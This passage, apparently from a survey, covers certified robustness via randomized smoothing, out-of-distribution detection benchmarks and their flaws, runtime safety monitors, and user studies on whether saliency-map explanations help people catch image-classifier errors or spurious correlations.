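Here $p_A$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class, and $p_B$ is the probability that it gets the second most common class. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.326, because 99% of values from a Gaussian lie below the point 2.326 standard deviations above its mean.

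*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) simplifies the formula by assuming that the runner-up gets all the remaining probability, so $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and $R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

The least stable case for a given $p_A$ is a flat boundary with "dog" on one side and "cat" on the other. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the "dog" side, the boundary is 1.16 from the image. Moving the image 0.5 toward the boundary lowers that share to 91%, and moving it 1.16 lowers it to 50%, where the answer can change.

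Developers can only estimate $p_A$ from a sample, so they use a cautious lower limit. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "dog", the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is 99.3%, which gives a radius of 1.23. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. Noise of 0.5 is heavy for pixel values between 0 and 1, so developers usually train the network on noisy images to keep it accurate.

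A radius of 1.16 is small for a photograph. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, increasing every color value by 1/255 produces a distance of 1.52, which is outside the certified region. If the left half of the image is black and the right half white, shifting the boundary by one pixel changes 224 pixels in all three colors, a distance of √672, or about 25.9. Rotating a photograph also moves its edges, so even a slight rotation usually falls outside the region. The classifier may still handle these changes correctly, but the certificate doesn't cover them. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions of smoothing to regions of other shapes, but each certificate still covers only its specified region.

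A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) distinguishes a classifier that gives the same answer throughout a region from one whose answer is also correct. If the cat-dog classifier labels almost every noisy copy of the airplane "dog", it gets a certificate for "dog".

### Should a model ignore a change or report it?

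A robust classifier should give the same answer before and after a harmless change, while a detector of changed data should detect that change. Li and colleagues argue that developers have to choose deliberately between these goals. If blurring a photograph leaves its features unchanged, no score computed from those features can detect the blur. Training for detection can also reduce robustness. For example, outlier exposure made a classifier less accurate on altered images of known classes.

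The conflict arises when the same features have to serve both purposes. A hospital could avoid this by using a classifier that ignores differences between scanners and a separate program that measures image noise and reports when a scanner changes.

Whether a user needs robustness or detection depends on what they know about the change. If tests have shown that the classifier handles noisy photographs well, the user can rely on its robustness, and flagging those photographs only wastes time. The user needs detection when a picture shows a new class, because even a robust classifier can't label it correctly. A hospital with a new scanner may need both. It can flag the scanner's images until doctors have labeled enough of them to measure the classifier's accuracy, then stop if the accuracy is good.

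A robot experiment shows that a model can fail on ordinary inputs and succeed on unusual ones. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tested OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions, in a simulator. The model completed 57 of 100 attempts with ordinary images, 17 of 100 with a black rectangle covering part of the view, and all 100 with altered colors. An alarm for unusual images would have been useful for the rectangle, but it would have been unnecessary for the colors and would have missed the 43 failures with ordinary images. It is unclear why altered colors would help the robot. All the attempts used one random seed, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

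### Small changes can also fool a detector

Detection scores, like logits, are calculated from the input, so an attacker can search for small changes to the input that raise or lower them. Higham, who co-edited a 2026 Royal Society journal issue on AI for safety-critical systems, writes that all AI classifiers seem susceptible to pixel changes that people can't see. An attacker might therefore alter an image of an airplane until a detector built on such a classifier accepts it, or alter an image of a dog until the detector flags it.

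Developers can defend a detector in the same ways as a classifier, by training it on attacked images or by certifying its decisions. Randomized smoothing applies directly if developers treat "accept" and "flag" as two classes. If a detector flags 99% of the copies of an airplane photograph with noise of 0.5 added, the smoothed detector will flag every image within a distance of 1.16 of the original, so an attacker can't hide the airplane with a smaller change.

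Smoothing protects the detector's decision on one photograph, whether right or wrong. If the detector wrongly accepts almost every noisy copy of another airplane, smoothing certifies that mistake too. The noise can also make every image look unusual, so developers may need to fit the detector to noisy in-distribution images before the certificates are useful.

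## Do detection benchmarks measure what a safety monitor needs?

To test a detector, researchers usually train a classifier on one dataset, then treat new images from that dataset as ID and images from other datasets as OOD. They then rank detectors by AUROC. Whether an image counts as ID or OOD depends only on which dataset it came from, not on whether the classifier got it right.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 recent papers and found that they didn't use datasets consistently, which made results hard to compare. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, standardizes the test data for four in-distribution datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and ImageNet-200) and covers about 40 methods. The table gives average AUROCs for six of these methods, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer, and LogitNorm normalizes the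 logits during training.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| LogitNorm | 0.923 | 0.967 | 0.746 | 0.915 |

No method is best on every dataset, and ASH, the best of the six on ImageNet, is the worst on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, ASH beats MSP by more than 10 points on far-OOD data but by only 2 on near-OOD data. The highest near-OOD result on ImageNet was 0.822, from ASH on a network trained with AugMix, which blends altered copies of training images with the originals.

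These results date from 2023. Larger pretrained models such as DINOv3 have since done better on parts of the benchmark, but that doesn't show that the detectors themselves are better.

### Test images that contain known classes

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet. In three of them, over half the images contained an object from an ImageNet class (59.5% in Places, 57.0% in Species and 53.4% in SSB-Easy). The share was 41.6% in SSB-Hard and 25.6% in Textures, but only 2.5% in the iNaturalist set. Some classes overlapped by definition, such as "hayfield" with ImageNet's "hay". Other images also showed an ImageNet object, such as a plate next to a table knife.

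These images can make a better classifier look like a worse detector. One picture showed a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. A transformer confidently recognized the oranges, so the image counted as a missed detection. A weaker ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so the image counted as detected. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images from their sample of Species, the transformer's FPR@95 fell by 26 points with MSP and 33 points with Mahalanobis distance.

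SSB-Hard is one of OpenOOD's two near-OOD sets for ImageNet. Suppose 41.6% of its images contain known objects and score like ordinary ID images. A detector that ranked all the other images perfectly would then have an AUROC of only 0.584 + 0.416 × 0.5, or about 0.79. A score of 0.75 on this set may be much closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

To avoid the problem, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images from 64 new classes, and checked every image for known objects. The best detector they tested, Mahalanobis distance with a transformer pretrained on a larger set of classes, accepted an average of 27.5% of the images in each class. The rate varied widely between classes, reaching 98% for Galápagos fur seals and 84% for donuts.

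Any detector should easily flag artificial images that are plain black, white or gray. In tests with a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet, maximum softmax probability flagged every such image, while Mahalanobis distance accepted all of them. A broken or covered camera could produce these images, but a benchmark made up only of photographs would not reveal the failure.

### Where does OOD begin?

Even with clean images, a benchmark can mix semantic and covariate shift, so a detector may score well by responding to a change in style. Yang and colleagues designed ImageNet-OOD to reduce this problem, and the best detectors lost nearly all of their lead over MSP on it.

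*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that no sharp line separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. It compares the problem to the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains of sand someone can remove from a heap before it stops being a heap. For example, an "African bush elephant" may count as OOD because the training label was "African elephant".

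The IS-OOD benchmark measures how far test images have shifted from ImageNet. It splits each image's CLIP features into a content part and a style part, then measures each part's distance from the nearest ImageNet image. These distances are used to sort the test images into eight levels of semantic shift, for content, and eight levels of covariate shift, for style.

Long and colleagues tested eight detectors with a ResNet-50. For most, AUROC rose nearly 40 points from the lowest level of semantic shift to the highest. A single AUROC therefore depends heavily on which levels the test set contains. MSP gained an average of 5.6 points per level, but GradNorm, a score based on gradients, gained only 1.3, so it may be responding to something other than content.

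Among real photographs, a larger covariate shift made new classes slightly harder for most methods to detect, but among generated images with strong styles, such as paper cutouts, it often made them easier to detect. These measurements depend on CLIP, and two images that are close in CLIP's embedding space may be far apart in another network's.

### Why results may not carry over

Many detectors have settings that developers must choose. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier papers, including the one that introduced the Mahalanobis score, for choosing these settings with data from the same OOD sets used in the final test. In practice, developers don't have examples of the inputs that will cause trouble later. OpenOOD v1.5 provides separate validation images whose classes don't appear in the test data. For ImageNet, though, these images come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the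 far-OOD test sets, so the chosen settings may still suit that source's style.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that papers often set a different threshold for each OOD dataset, while a deployed system needs one threshold for all inputs. AUROC also doesn't show how precisely the developer must set that threshold. Suppose one detector gives every ID image a score of 0.1 and every OOD image 0.9, while another gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Both have an AUROC of 1, but a small error in the threshold could make the second detector flag every ID image or miss every OOD image.

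Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a measure that averages the rates of false alarms and missed OOD inputs over all thresholds from 0 to 1. It gives the first detector 0.10 and the second 0.49, where lower is better. However, rescaling a detector's scores changes the measure, which makes it hard to compare different kinds of scores.

Rankings also depend on the network. ASH and ReAct, two of the best methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50, did much worse with transformers. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* examined the effect of changing the network on four datasets of small images. With convolutional networks, scores based on the gap between the top classes did best on near-OOD data, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the shift grew. With transformers, the leading scores mostly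 measured how poorly a few main directions could reconstruct an input's features. With both kinds of network, simple probability-based scores were best at catching errors on ID images.

The same paper proposes a way to choose detectors without any OOD data. It measures how tightly the training features cluster around their class means and how well those means line up with the final layer's weights. A model trained on these measurements from one network architecture predicted a shortlist of good detectors for another. Compared with always using the single best detector, this reduced the average gap to the best possible choice by 55% to 80%. But the calculation uses the best detector on each shortlist, which a developer would still have to identify.

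### Judging a monitor by the errors it stops

A runtime monitor checks a network's predictions during use and rejects those that seem unsafe. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it rejects and how many correct ones it lets through. This criterion ignores where the input came from, so nobody has to decide which inputs count as out-of-distribution (OOD). In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38% as the images got brighter, with no obvious point at which they became OOD.

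One study tested two networks on each of 27 OOD datasets, including new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. It simulated a perfect OOD detector using the true ID and OOD labels. Even on datasets of new classes, this detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in the median case, because it accepted every misclassified ID image. It missed more errors on altered and attacked images, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

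Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors under both criteria and got different rankings. Outside-the-Box, which flags features outside the ranges found in training, caught the most errors but did not stand out as much at catching OOD inputs. For the other five monitors, the researchers used the threshold that worked best in each test, which a developer could not know in advance. They also improved Outside-the-Box by leaving out misclassified training images when setting its ranges, which raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% without reducing the share of alarms that were right.

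*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same criterion to study how to choose thresholds. The criterion suits users who mainly want to avoid wrong answers, and developers can apply it whenever they have labeled test data.

The main objection is that an unfamiliar input may deserve a flag even if the answer is right. Suppose 100 photographs are so dark that a cat-dog classifier can only guess, and it gets 50 right. Under Guérin and colleagues' criterion, a monitor that flags all 100 raises 50 false alarms, but nobody had a good reason to trust those 50 answers. Hodge and colleagues agree that an OOD input to an autonomous system is not necessarily unsafe, but they point out that the evidence for the system's safety applies only under certain operating conditions.

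The two criteria are useful for different decisions. Errors on labeled data show how well a monitor works under conditions developers have tested. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs can warn them that those tests may no longer apply.

### How many alarms are right?

Benchmarks often contain thousands of OOD images, but they may be rare in use. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD, and its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs and 60% of OOD inputs (an FPR@95 of 60%). That FPR is realistic. For the 12 networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested without extra pretraining, even the best detector for each accepted between 54% and 64% of NINCO images on average.

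| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| ID inputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 535 | 9,465 | 10,000 |

The monitor catches 40 of the 100 OOD inputs and raises 495 false alarms, so only 40 of its 535 alarms, or 7.5%, are right. In general, if a share π of inputs is OOD, and the monitor flags a share c of OOD inputs and a share f of ID inputs, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1 - \pi) f}$$

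If half of the inputs were OOD, 89% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, but its AUROC and FPR@95 would not change. Even if the detector caught all 100 OOD inputs at this threshold, only 17% of its alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct while it still caught 40 OOD inputs, the monitor could flag only about 0.4% of ID inputs instead of 5%.

Some of the 495 false alarms may still be useful. Suppose the classifier gets 10% of ID inputs wrong, which is 990 errors, and the monitor flags 200 of these. Every answer to an input from a new class is also wrong, so 240 of the 535 alarms, or 45%, stop a wrong answer. The monitor still misses 850 of the 1,090 errors.

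The rarity of OOD inputs also strengthens Guérin and colleagues' argument. With this classifier and equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, a perfect OOD detector would catch 91% of all errors. If only 1% of inputs are OOD, it would catch 9%, because almost all the errors would be on ID inputs.

### What safety assurance requires

Developers of safety-critical systems such as autonomous vehicles have to present a safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. As Hodge and colleagues explain, the argument holds only within the operational design domain, the conditions for which the developers designed the system. A monitor must detect when the system leaves those conditions or breaks one of its safety requirements.

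An alarm is useful only if the system has a safe response to it, such as prompting a person to take over or switching to a simpler mode with reduced performance. Developers also have to plan what happens afterward, since a lasting change in operating conditions may require new training data and an updated safety case.

Hodge and colleagues consider a low rate of missed OOD inputs more important than a high AUROC in safety-critical uses. But too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it. At ten images per second, a monitor that flags 5% of ID images raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. Developers could require several unusual images in a row before the system reacts, but this delays the response to real danger.

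A safety monitor also has to be fast. A robot moving through a crowd, for example, needs an alarm before it acts, so developers have to know the longest time a check can take. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times, and even fewer consider the worst case. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, MSP and the maximum logit added almost nothing to the classifier's running time, but some methods, including nearest neighbors, could take orders of magnitude longer.

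The monitor should also ignore changes that don't affect the task. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is unfamiliar, but it shouldn't stop the robot. To detect a gradual change, such as plants growing around a farm robot, the monitor needs to track many inputs over time, because each image may look normal on its own.

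The harm a wrong prediction causes depends on the whole system. Missing a pedestrian may be harmless if another sensor detects the person, but even one miss could cause an accident if nothing else checks the prediction. Hodge and colleagues therefore warn against treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. Even a system that works correctly 99% of the time could cause serious harm in the remaining 1%.

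## Can explanations show people that a model is out of its depth?

An alarm doesn't show what is wrong with an input, and many wrong answers raise no alarm. Developers therefore often show users an explanation along with the prediction. If a cat-dog classifier labels an airplane "dog" and a heat map highlights the wing, the user may realize that the label makes no sense. If the map highlights the grass behind a real dog, the user may suspect that the network relies on a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task.

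A 2016 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues encouraged this hope. According to *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), they deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Participants saw ten predictions and said whether they trusted the model, then saw explanations of the same predictions. The explanations lowered their trust, as intended. But the case was very simple, with two classes and an obvious bias.

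### How the explanations are computed

Post hoc explanations describe a prediction made by a network that is already trained. Most are heat maps, which give each pixel or region a number for how much it affects the predicted class's score, F.

A gradient map shows the size of the derivative of F with respect to each pixel, which is how quickly the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image.

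A gradient can miss a feature whose effect has leveled off. Suppose the score rises by 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays constant. If the feature's value is 2, its gradient is 0, even though the feature raised the score. Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients on a straight path from a baseline input $\bar{x}$, such as a black image, to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

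With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The feature's attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the amount it raised the score.

LIME, the method from the wolf experiment, needs only the network's outputs. It hides random parts of the input and records the predictions. It then fits a simple model to them, such as a weighted sum of the visible parts, and gives the weights as the explanation.

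SHAP approximates Shapley values, an idea from game theory. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that part is added, over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 50% when everything is hidden, 80% for the animal alone, 60% for the background alone, and 95% for the whole picture. The animal adds 30 points if added first and 35 if added second, so its value is 32.5 points. The background's value is 12.5 points, and the two values add up to the full difference of 45 points.

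TCAV tests for a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. The user collects pictures with and without stripes, and a linear classifier learns to separate their features in a hidden layer. The classifier gives a direction in feature space that stands for "more striped". The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction would raise the model's score for that class.

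A counterfactual is the most similar input that would get a different prediction:

$$x' = \arg\min_{x'} \; \text{dist}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

For a picture labeled "dog", it might be the same picture with slightly more pointed ears, which the network labels "cat".

None of these methods reports whether the input is familiar or the answer is right, so the user has to infer that from how the explanation looks.

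### Does the wrong model produce a strange heat map?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested 15 explanation methods on images of clothing. They compared heat maps from a network trained on clothing with maps of the same images from networks trained on other data. The table gives results for four methods. Visual similarity is measured by the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones. Rank correlation measures how similarly the two maps rank the pixels by importance.

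| Method | Digit network, visual similarity | Digit network, rank correlation | ImageNet network, visual similarity | ImageNet network, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.57 | −0.002 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | −0.003 | 0.67 | −0.002 |
| LIME | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The gradient maps from the digit network looked much like the correct ones, although rank correlations show that they ranked the pixels in an unrelated order. Some methods copy the shape of the input into the map. One of the 15 multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so a black background stays blank whatever the network has learned. A user could notice that the maps were different only by comparing them with maps from a network trained on clothing, and a user who had that network wouldn't need the digit network.

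Guided backpropagation, which changes how gradients pass through ReLUs, produced almost the same maps after the researchers replaced the weights in the later layers of an ImageNet network with random numbers. Someone looking at the maps would therefore not be able to tell that those layers were broken.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predicted breeds and heat maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. They rejected a model with a randomly reset last layer and one trained on mislabeled images, and they didn't recommend a model tested on breeds missing from its training data. But they relied mainly on the predicted labels, which they could see were wrong.

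The maps mattered more for a model that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that its maps didn't highlight what they expected. With gradient maps and SmoothGrad, its median rating was 2, compared with 4 for a sound model. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both models.

Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might rely less on labels in tasks they know nothing about. This gap is important because users who can't judge the label themselves need an explanation most.

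### Can people find a spurious signal they were not told about?

Heat maps can confirm a suspicion. In the 2020 study, the researchers pasted all the birds in a training set onto a picture of the sky and all the dogs onto a picture of a bamboo forest. The network trained on these images classified the backgrounds with 97% accuracy even with no animal in them. The heat maps clearly emphasized the background, but the researchers already knew to look there.

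Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help when the user doesn't know which spurious signal to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognize dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images from other classes. They called the network spurious if more than 85% of the predictions switched to the class trained with the signal, and normal if fewer than 10% switched, whichever signal and class they tested.

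They then compared heat maps in three ways:

- **Known signal:** how closely the spurious network's map of an image with the signal matches an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern:** how similar the two networks' maps are for images without the signal. A high value means that someone who sees only ordinary images gets no warning.
- **False alarm:** how similar the two networks' maps are for images with the signal. A high value means that the map may wrongly accuse a normal network. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal one.

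The table gives the visual similarities for the hospital tag.

| Measure | Bone age, gradient | Bone age, guided backpropagation | Dog breeds, gradient | Dog breeds, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| False alarm, ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

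The heat maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For dog breeds, the normal network's gradient maps matched the ideal map slightly better than the spurious network's did. None of the heat map methods reliably revealed the blur. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it was less prone to false alarms. It also struggled with the blur.

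The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. A similarity of 0.37 is weak on the paper's scale, so the gradient maps of the two networks differed on ordinary images. But a user normally has only one network, and the maps of two normal networks might differ too.

The user study gives more direct evidence. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told some participants about possible spurious signals and told the others nothing. The table gives the median rating, where 5 means "definitely" recommending the model.

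| Explanation | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Spurious, not told | Spurious, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the spurious model. The explanations lowered the median from 4 to 3, which left people undecided. Those who saw influential training examples were just as undecided about the normal model. Even among participants who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected the spurious model.

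Explanations are therefore most useful for checking whether a network relies on a specific, visible signal. A developer who suspects hospital tags can compute a heat map for the class the tag would favor, on an image that contains a tag. But the researchers used a simpler test to find out which networks relied on the tag: they added it to other images and counted how many predictions changed.

### Explanations that rely on unfamiliar inputs

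LIME and SHAP explain a network's prediction by running it on altered inputs, many of which are out-of-distribution. Suppose the probability of "dog" falls from 95% to 40% when a gray square covers the dog's ears. The network may rely on the ears, but it was not trained on dogs with gray squares on their heads, so it may also be reacting to the square. The explanation combines many such responses and may describe behavior that the network never shows on real photographs. Integrated Gradients has a similar weakness if its baseline is a black image, because it then computes gradients on unnaturally dark copies of the photograph.

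Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can hide a classifier's bias from LIME and SHAP, which query a model mostly on altered inputs. Their classifier detects altered inputs and applies a harmless rule to them, but applies a biased rule to real inputs. As a result, LIME and SHAP's explanations mostly reflect the harmless rule.

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, tried to solve the problem by giving unfamiliar images less weight. One of the methods they modified, RISE, covers random parts of an image many times. Their version computes the heat map as

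$$S = \sum_j p(c \mid P_j) \, s_j \, M_j$$

where $M_j$ marks the visible pixels, $P_j$ is the partly covered image, and $p(c \mid P_j)$ is the probability of class c. The new term is $s_j$, an estimate of how likely $P_j$ is to come from the training distribution.

With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the brightest point of the new map fell inside the labeled object in 97.0% of images, compared with 95.8% for ordinary RISE. With another network and dataset, the new maps had a lower rate than ordinary RISE, 94.0% compared with 95.3%. Participants in a 39-person study strongly preferred the new maps, but the study didn't test whether the maps helped them find errors.

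The correction also makes the explanation depend on a feature-based OOD detector, which has its own blind spots. Qiu and colleagues define the score as 1 for the original image and 0 for a completely gray one, so the original counts as fully familiar even if it is an airplane shown to a cat-dog classifier. The method may better explain a prediction on an ordinary photograph, but it can't reveal that the original photograph was unusual.

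Limiting explanations to ID inputs can also make them much harder to compute. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies exact explanations, such as a set of pixels that guarantees the prediction whatever the other pixels are. In its example, a decision tree distinguishes images of the digits 0 and 1. A few pixels may settle the answer for every real 0 or 1, but not if the remaining pixels can form a picture of a cat. To exclude such pictures, the guarantee has to be limited to images that an OOD detector accepts.

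Amir and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, computing such an explanation is at least as hard as computing the same kind of explanation for the detector. Suppose a classifier gives one label to the image in question and another to every other image. Any change to the image changes its label, so changing certain pixels can produce an ID image with a different label exactly when the detector accepts at least one of the changed images. A method that can explain the classifier can therefore also answer questions about the detector.

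For a generalized form of decision tree, finding the smallest set of features whose change can alter the prediction normally takes polynomial time. When a neural network detector determines which inputs count as in-distribution, the same problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems. The result concerns the worst case, so approximate explanations may still be practical. It also matters mainly for simple classifiers, because explaining a neural network exactly is already so hard that adding the detector doesn't move the problem into a harder class.

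### Do odd heat maps come with wrong answers?

Even a faithful heat map is a useful warning only if odd maps accompany wrong answers more often than right ones. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, using pictures from wildlife cameras at four locations. They used Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from the activations of a late layer, weighted by their effect on the class score. The maps' fidelity, which measures how well they reflect what the prediction depends on, averaged 0.778 for ID images but was 0.584 for a new location.

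Some of the maps highlighted tree branches even though the network had identified the animal correctly. A user who took this as a sign of an error would have rejected correct answers. The maps might still have been a fair warning that the network relied partly on the branches, but a user can't tell whether it did or whether the explanation was wrong.

The largest direct test so far found that saliency maps were almost no help in catching errors. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a transformer on chest X-rays from one US hospital. They tested both networks at that hospital, at Stanford Hospital, and at two hospitals in Hanoi, with over 300,000 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false, depending on the network and site.

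The researchers measured how strongly each heat map concentrated on the chest by dividing the chest's share of the highlighting by its share of the image's area. If the chest covers half of the image and gets 80% of the highlighting, the value is 1.6. They compared this ratio with a simple confidence score, the distance between the network's output and its decision threshold. The table gives the AUROC for separating true from false findings with the convolutional network and Grad-CAM.

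| Score | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

The heat maps were informative only in Hanoi, and even there they were less informative than confidence. Adding them to a detector that already used confidence never helped much, and the results rule out a gain of more than 0.011 in AUROC for either network at any site. LIME and SHAP gave similar results on smaller samples.

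The relation between maps and errors also differed between hospitals. Among findings with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often false at the training hospital but more often true in Hanoi. As a result, when a detector that had learned the training hospital's pattern used the maps in Hanoi, its AUROC fell by 0.023.

Chapagai and colleagues give one reason why some maps add little. When a network's features are averages over the image, the logit for a class can be written as

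$$z_c = b_c + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{u=1}^{n} \text{map}_c(u)$$

where $b_c$ is a constant and $\text{map}_c(u)$ is the value of the class activation map, a close relative of Grad-CAM, at position u. The map shows how the score is spread over the image, but its average can't disagree with the score. If the network is wrongly confident, the map simply shows where that confidence came from.

The test is limited because a map can lie entirely on the chest and still mark the wrong spot. A radiologist might notice this, but it is weak evidence that the finding is false, because the convolutional network's maps often marked the wrong spot even when the patient did have the condition. In 57.5% of cases, the map's brightest point fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined, compared with 88.8% for points that other radiologists had marked.

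### How do people interpret a plausible map?

More recent user studies mostly support the doubts Adebayo and colleagues raised. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, reports that people tend to assume the AI is right when a heat map highlights an informative area. Heat maps can also lead people to accept wrong predictions, especially when they are easy to use. In one study, heat maps led even medical experts to see disease in normal images.

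Part of the problem is that people judge a map by what they expect to see. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports that, while preparing a study of text models, its researchers noticed that they considered a map good when it highlighted the words they would have chosen. The study's participants preferred maps drawn by people to maps from Integrated Gradients, but only when the model's answer was correct.

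A bad explanation can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments, one of them with another biased wolf-husky classifier, in which people had to learn to predict a model's decisions. One group saw maps that marked the most eye-catching parts of each image regardless of the model, and such maps made people worse at the task. Chapagai and colleagues also cite a randomized study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model.

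Many studies still measure whether people like or trust an explanation. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated heat maps by how much they agreed with statements such as "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." Agreement is good only if the classification is right. When it is wrong, a more convincing map could make the error harder to notice.

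### Using explanations as detection scores

A program can also use an explanation without showing it to anyone. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the explanation's size as a detection score. The method looks for a minimal set of pixels that settles the prediction. A verification program proves that, as long as those pixels stay the same, no change of up to 5% in the others can alter the answer. A large set means that small changes to many different pixels could matter.

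In one test on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the average explanation contained 177 pixels for correct answers and 399 for wrong ones. When a digit network was shown grayscale CIFAR-10 images and traffic signs, explanation size detected them with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.98, better than MSP. But this was an easy, far-OOD test. The method is also slow. Even its fastest version averaged 42 seconds per explanation for the convolutional digit network and 251 seconds for the one trained on traffic signs.

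In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (2025), Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio measure how far an input's features are from those of counterfactuals in each of the other classes. They average these distances and divide the result by the input's distance from the mean of the training features. Inputs with low scores are more likely to be out of distribution, on the theory that unfamiliar inputs lie closer to the boundaries between classes. The simplest version saves time by using the nearest training example with a different label as the counterfactual.

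With CIFAR-100 as ID data, this version accepted 14% of OOD images at the 95% threshold, compared with 50% for ViM, the best of the other methods. With ImageNet-200, it had the best average of the methods compared, but it accepted 74% of the images in the near-OOD set SSB-Hard, compared with 66% for MSP.

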